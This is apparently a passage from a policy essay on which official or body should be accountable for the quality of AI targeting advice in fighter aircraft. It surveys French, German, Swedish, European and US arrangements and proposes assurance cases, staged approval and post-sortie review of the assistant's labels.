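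France also has an agency for defence AI, AMIAD, created in May 2024. According to an organisational text from the Ministry of the Armed Forces, AMIAD's director exercises "the responsibility of technical authority" for defence AI on the ministry's behalf. No other official in the countries considered here has a title so close to owner of advice quality. But the title doesn't make clear whether the director could stop a squadron from using an assistant that the DGA had accepted.

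The director's independence is also open to question. The same text gives the director power to sign defence contracts. Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale fighter, has a memorandum of understanding with AMIAD, and the two will research and develop several uses of AI in air combat, according to Theatrum Belli's *Collaboration entre Dassault Aviation et l’Agence ministérielle pour l’IA de défense (AMIAD)*. People who help to build such software will understand it much better than an outside inspector could, but they will also find it harder to reject.

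### Germany and Sweden

Germany gives these jobs to different bodies. The procurement office, BAAINBw, buys equipment and checks it against the contract, the Bundeswehr's aviation office decides on airworthiness, and lawyers in the defence ministry review new weapons. Sweden divides them similarly. Its materiel administration, FMV, buys equipment, a military inspectorate oversees flight safety, and a standing delegation has examined weapons projects under international law since 1974.

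Each of these bodies could do its job properly and the AI could still label the friendly aircraft in the running example "hostile" if the contract contained no limit on that error and none of the other reviews required one.

The question may soon matter in practice in Sweden, where Saab says its AI agents for the Gripen E are ready and waiting for the procurement agency and the air force. Somebody in one of those organisations will have to decide whether the agents' advice is good enough. Saab hasn't publicly identified that person.

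### FCAS and GCAP

Europe's two big fighter programmes offered a chance to name an owner for advice quality before anyone built the aircraft. One of them, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), lost its crewed jet in June 2026, when Germany and France agreed to end joint development of the aircraft. Spain was also a partner in the programme. A German official said that the "combat cloud", a network linking aircraft and drones, would continue, according to Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse*. Existing contracts run out at the end of 2026, and German and Spanish companies want their governments to keep paying for the technology, Sprenger (2026) reported in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*. European plans were still unsettled in August (Aviation Week's *Europe’s Future Fighter Race Enters Crunch Time*).

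Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE at least discussed the ethics of FCAS in public, through a forum on responsible technology they set up for the project. Its members tried out a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI on target-recognition software. The exercise was useful, but software didn't have to pass it before going into an aircraft.

Sharing a combat cloud without a common fighter could make it harder to name an owner for advice quality. A label produced by German software might appear on a Spanish pilot's display in a different type of aircraft. Germany's reviewers would have examined the software for German pilots, and Spain's might treat the label as incoming data rather than as advice from an assistant.

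The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), run by Britain, Italy and Japan, is doing better. In July 2026 it awarded an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion for a stealth fighter due by 2035, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing secures £4.6bn deal for next stage of GCAP fighter project* (2026). An agency manages the programme for the three governments. The contractor, a joint venture called Edgewing, is the "design authority", according to Taylor's *Next-generation fighter design work funded under trinational program* (2026). That makes Edgewing responsible for the design, but it can't independently judge the advice its own product gives.

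The July announcements mention AI as a feature of the aircraft but name no official to approve its advice. The partners could still name one, since the contract covers detailed design and runs until about the end of 2027. Even if they don't, JSP 936 requires the RAISO to be satisfied that any AI Britain uses from abroad meets British policy. The RAISO would find that difficult to judge if a partner kept the training data secret.

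### American candidates

The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, formerly its digital and AI office, helps others test AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting programme. The core rules require a test strategy, but the AI-specific content, such as which measures to use and how to describe the operating conditions, comes from the office's supplementary guidance. Together, the two would cover a programme's testing well, but writing the guidance doesn't give the office a say in whether pilots may use the resulting system.

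Fighter tactics already have owners of a sort. Experienced pilots at the US Air Force Warfare Center in Nevada and its test units try out tactics and write the manuals that squadrons train from. The Navy has a similar centre at Fallon, Nevada. These pilots are probably the best available judges of whether a recommended shot is sensible. They could advise squadrons never to fire beyond visual range on the assistant's label alone. They can also recommend against fielding equipment, but someone else usually makes that decision.

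The Autonomous Warfare Command is the newest candidate, but not a very promising one as currently planned. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters for the whole military's drones and robots. A memo of 30 November sets targets for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". An assistant in a crewed fighter would probably fall outside that mission unless the same software also directed uncrewed wingmen.

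The command might get the power to test. A Senate bill would create a very similar headquarters with its own budget and "operational test authority", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, though it was only a Senate proposal as of that article. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the November memo. But a command set up to field drones quickly would then be testing its own drones, a conflict Congress put DOT&E outside the services to avoid.

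The Army has moved in the same direction. It plans to give one office sole authority over buying its priority autonomous systems, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). That may well speed up buying, but judging what the Army has bought is a different job.

### What an owner could sign

An assurance case is like the safety case that British weapon teams write, but its main claim needn't be about safety. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes basing approval of US defence AI on explicit "assurance claims", each with supporting evidence, and maintaining them after the system enters service. The same method could work for tactical advice, with a main claim about whom the pilot shoots at rather than whether the aircraft flies safely.

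For the friendly aircraft with the failed transponder, the case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Pilots using this version will shoot at fewer than 1 in 500 such aircraft, and will miss no more enemies than pilots without it |
| Conditions of use | Patrols in one named region, with a command aircraft on the radio and at least 30 seconds to decide |
| Evidence | 400 test contacts shown to the assistant, 100 wrong labels shown to pilots, and a comparison with unaided pilots |
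| Remaining doubt | Simulated radar echoes, battle damage, and enemies who imitate a friend in trouble |
| Signatory | A senior officer outside both the programme and the squadron's chain of command |

Suppose the assistant calls 6 of the 400 friendly aircraft hostile (1.5%), and pilots accept 4 of the 100 wrong labels (4%). The best estimate is that pilots would shoot at 1.5% × 4% = 0.06% of friendly aircraft, or about 1 in 1,700, so the claim looks safe.

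But the samples are small. At 95% confidence, the assistant's true error rate could be as high as 3%, and pilots might accept up to 9% of its wrong labels. Multiplying those limits gives 0.27%, or about 1 in 370, so the tests haven't established the claim. The signatory could accept a weaker claim of 1 in 300 or ask for more evidence. If testers doubled both sets of trials and saw the same error rates, the combined limit would fall to about 0.18%, low enough to support the original claim.

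The multiplication is valid only if the 100 wrong labels are like those the assistant produces for these aircraft. Testers who planted only obvious misreadings would get too favourable a result. The trial conditions matter just as much. The pilots could call a command aircraft, so the case does not cover flights without radio contact. The assistant could be designed to stop recommending shots at silent contacts whenever the radio is down.

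The second half of the claim stops developers from passing with an assistant that never recommends a shot. It resembles JSP 936's "Globally At Least Equivalent" principle, under which AI may have to perform at least as well overall as whatever it replaces. An assistant can be better overall but much worse for a small group, which is a reason to keep the claim about failed transponders separate.

Allies would benefit from writing these cases in the same format. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU states cooperate on defence, published a white paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025. The agency doesn't approve national aircraft, so its recommendations can't block a bad assistant. But it already maintains shared airworthiness criteria for national authorities, and it could also maintain a list of awkward contacts that every assistant should be tested on.

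### Ranking threats before recommending shots

The signatory could approve the assistant in stages. At first, the assistant could record what it would have advised without showing the pilot anything. If the recorded advice was good, the signatory could allow the assistant to rank threats. Permission to recommend shots would need a further signature.

Gathering evidence through silent running takes few resources. Suppose a squadron flies 200 sorties a month and meets five friendly aircraft on each. That gives 1,000 encounters with known friends, perhaps one of which involves a failed transponder. Engineers could delete the transponder replies from all 1,000 recordings and run the assistant again to test it on known friends that appear not to answer.

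The edited recordings would be imperfect, because a power failure that silences a real transponder might also cut off the datalink, and a damaged aircraft may fly oddly. The same few aircraft would appear repeatedly, so 1,000 recordings would provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials. Peacetime flying includes hardly any enemies, so an assistant could be promoted for rarely calling friends hostile even if it missed nearly all real threats. The enemy contacts would therefore have to come from exercises and simulators.

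Ranking can also do harm, because a friendly aircraft at the top of the list will get more suspicion than it deserves, and a real threat further down may get too little attention. But the pilot still has to decide whether to attack, whereas a prompt with a missile already selected leaves much less to decide.

Stages also make it easier to react when something goes wrong. A commander in the middle of a campaign will be reluctant to switch an assistant off completely, but is more likely to limit it to ranking threats again while engineers investigate, because less is lost.

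### Checking the advice after each sortie

Fighter squadrons already review their flights in detail after landing, and they could include the assistant in those reviews. The aircraft would record the software version, the sensor data, each label with its stated confidence, and what the pilot did. A computer could then compare the labels with flight plans, airliners' transponder signals and the positions of allied aircraft. With ten sorties a day and ten contacts per sortie, it would have 100 labels to check each day. If it could identify 90 of the contacts, people would need to look at only the other ten.

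The review has to include contacts that nobody shot at. If an assistant calls airliners hostile every day and pilots keep ignoring it, the problem will not appear in any accident report, but a daily review would reveal it within a week. The review could also measure how often pilots accept wrong labels. The British risk rating and the American rules both rely on an assumption about that rate.

Pilots may dislike a permanent record of every warning they ignored. If commanders used the recordings for discipline, some pilots would follow the assistant to protect themselves and no longer check its advice independently. The squadron would need a rule that reviewers use the recordings only to correct the software and the training, except in cases of serious misconduct.

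### Objections to a single owner

The most serious objection to reviewing updates is delay. Suppose an update lets the assistant recognise a new enemy radar and would prevent the loss of one aircraft every 50 days. It also has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would lead to the loss of two aircraft before anyone noticed, and a review would catch 60% of such faults. On average, the review prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.06 losses, while each day of waiting adds 0.02. A review that takes more than three days therefore causes more losses than it prevents.

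The review could take up to 60 days on a quiet patrol where the same update would prevent only one loss in 1,000 days. A sensible owner would therefore have a fast procedure for war and a slower one for peacetime. If the tactical software is separate from the flight controls, neither procedure requires reopening the airworthiness approval.

Cost and skills are related problems. According to presentation notes in the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), "Responsible AI is not free" and budgets must cover training and technical assurance. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops about civilian AI, says that auditing an assurance case takes expertise in both safety and data science, and that auditors may reach different verdicts. A single owner would avoid such disagreements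 but could repeat the same mistake across assessments.

Secrecy is a better argument against publishing the results than against having an owner. The owner could keep the error rates classified, so that an enemy couldn't exploit them, and still tell the public which office signs off. Secrets between companies and allies are harder to handle, because the owner needs to see inside the software. The workshop report discusses dividing an assurance case into modules and hiding the inner part of one to protect a supplier's intellectual property. That might work for a display driver, but it would be a bad idea for the module that classifies contacts as hostile.

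A single owner might also approve its own criteria. If the same office chose the permitted error rate, ran the tests and signed the result, it could lower the standard whenever a favoured system failed. The jobs can be divided while one office still signs the result. Senior commanders, answerable to ministers, would decide how bad a wrong shot is compared with a missed one, testers would measure the errors, and the owner would decide whether the evidence met the standard.

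Accepting risk is largely the commander's job, and commanders will object to an owner of advice quality on that ground. US airworthiness rules already let commanders fly without a timely approval when the mission requires it. Similarly, a commander could overrule a refusal by the owner of advice quality for a limited time, in writing, after seeing the known errors.

However, a commander who flies an unapproved aircraft mainly endangers their own crew, while one who uses an unapproved assistant may put an airliner's passengers or an allied squadron at risk without their knowledge. A higher commander who is also responsible for the allied squadron should probably decide on that kind of override.
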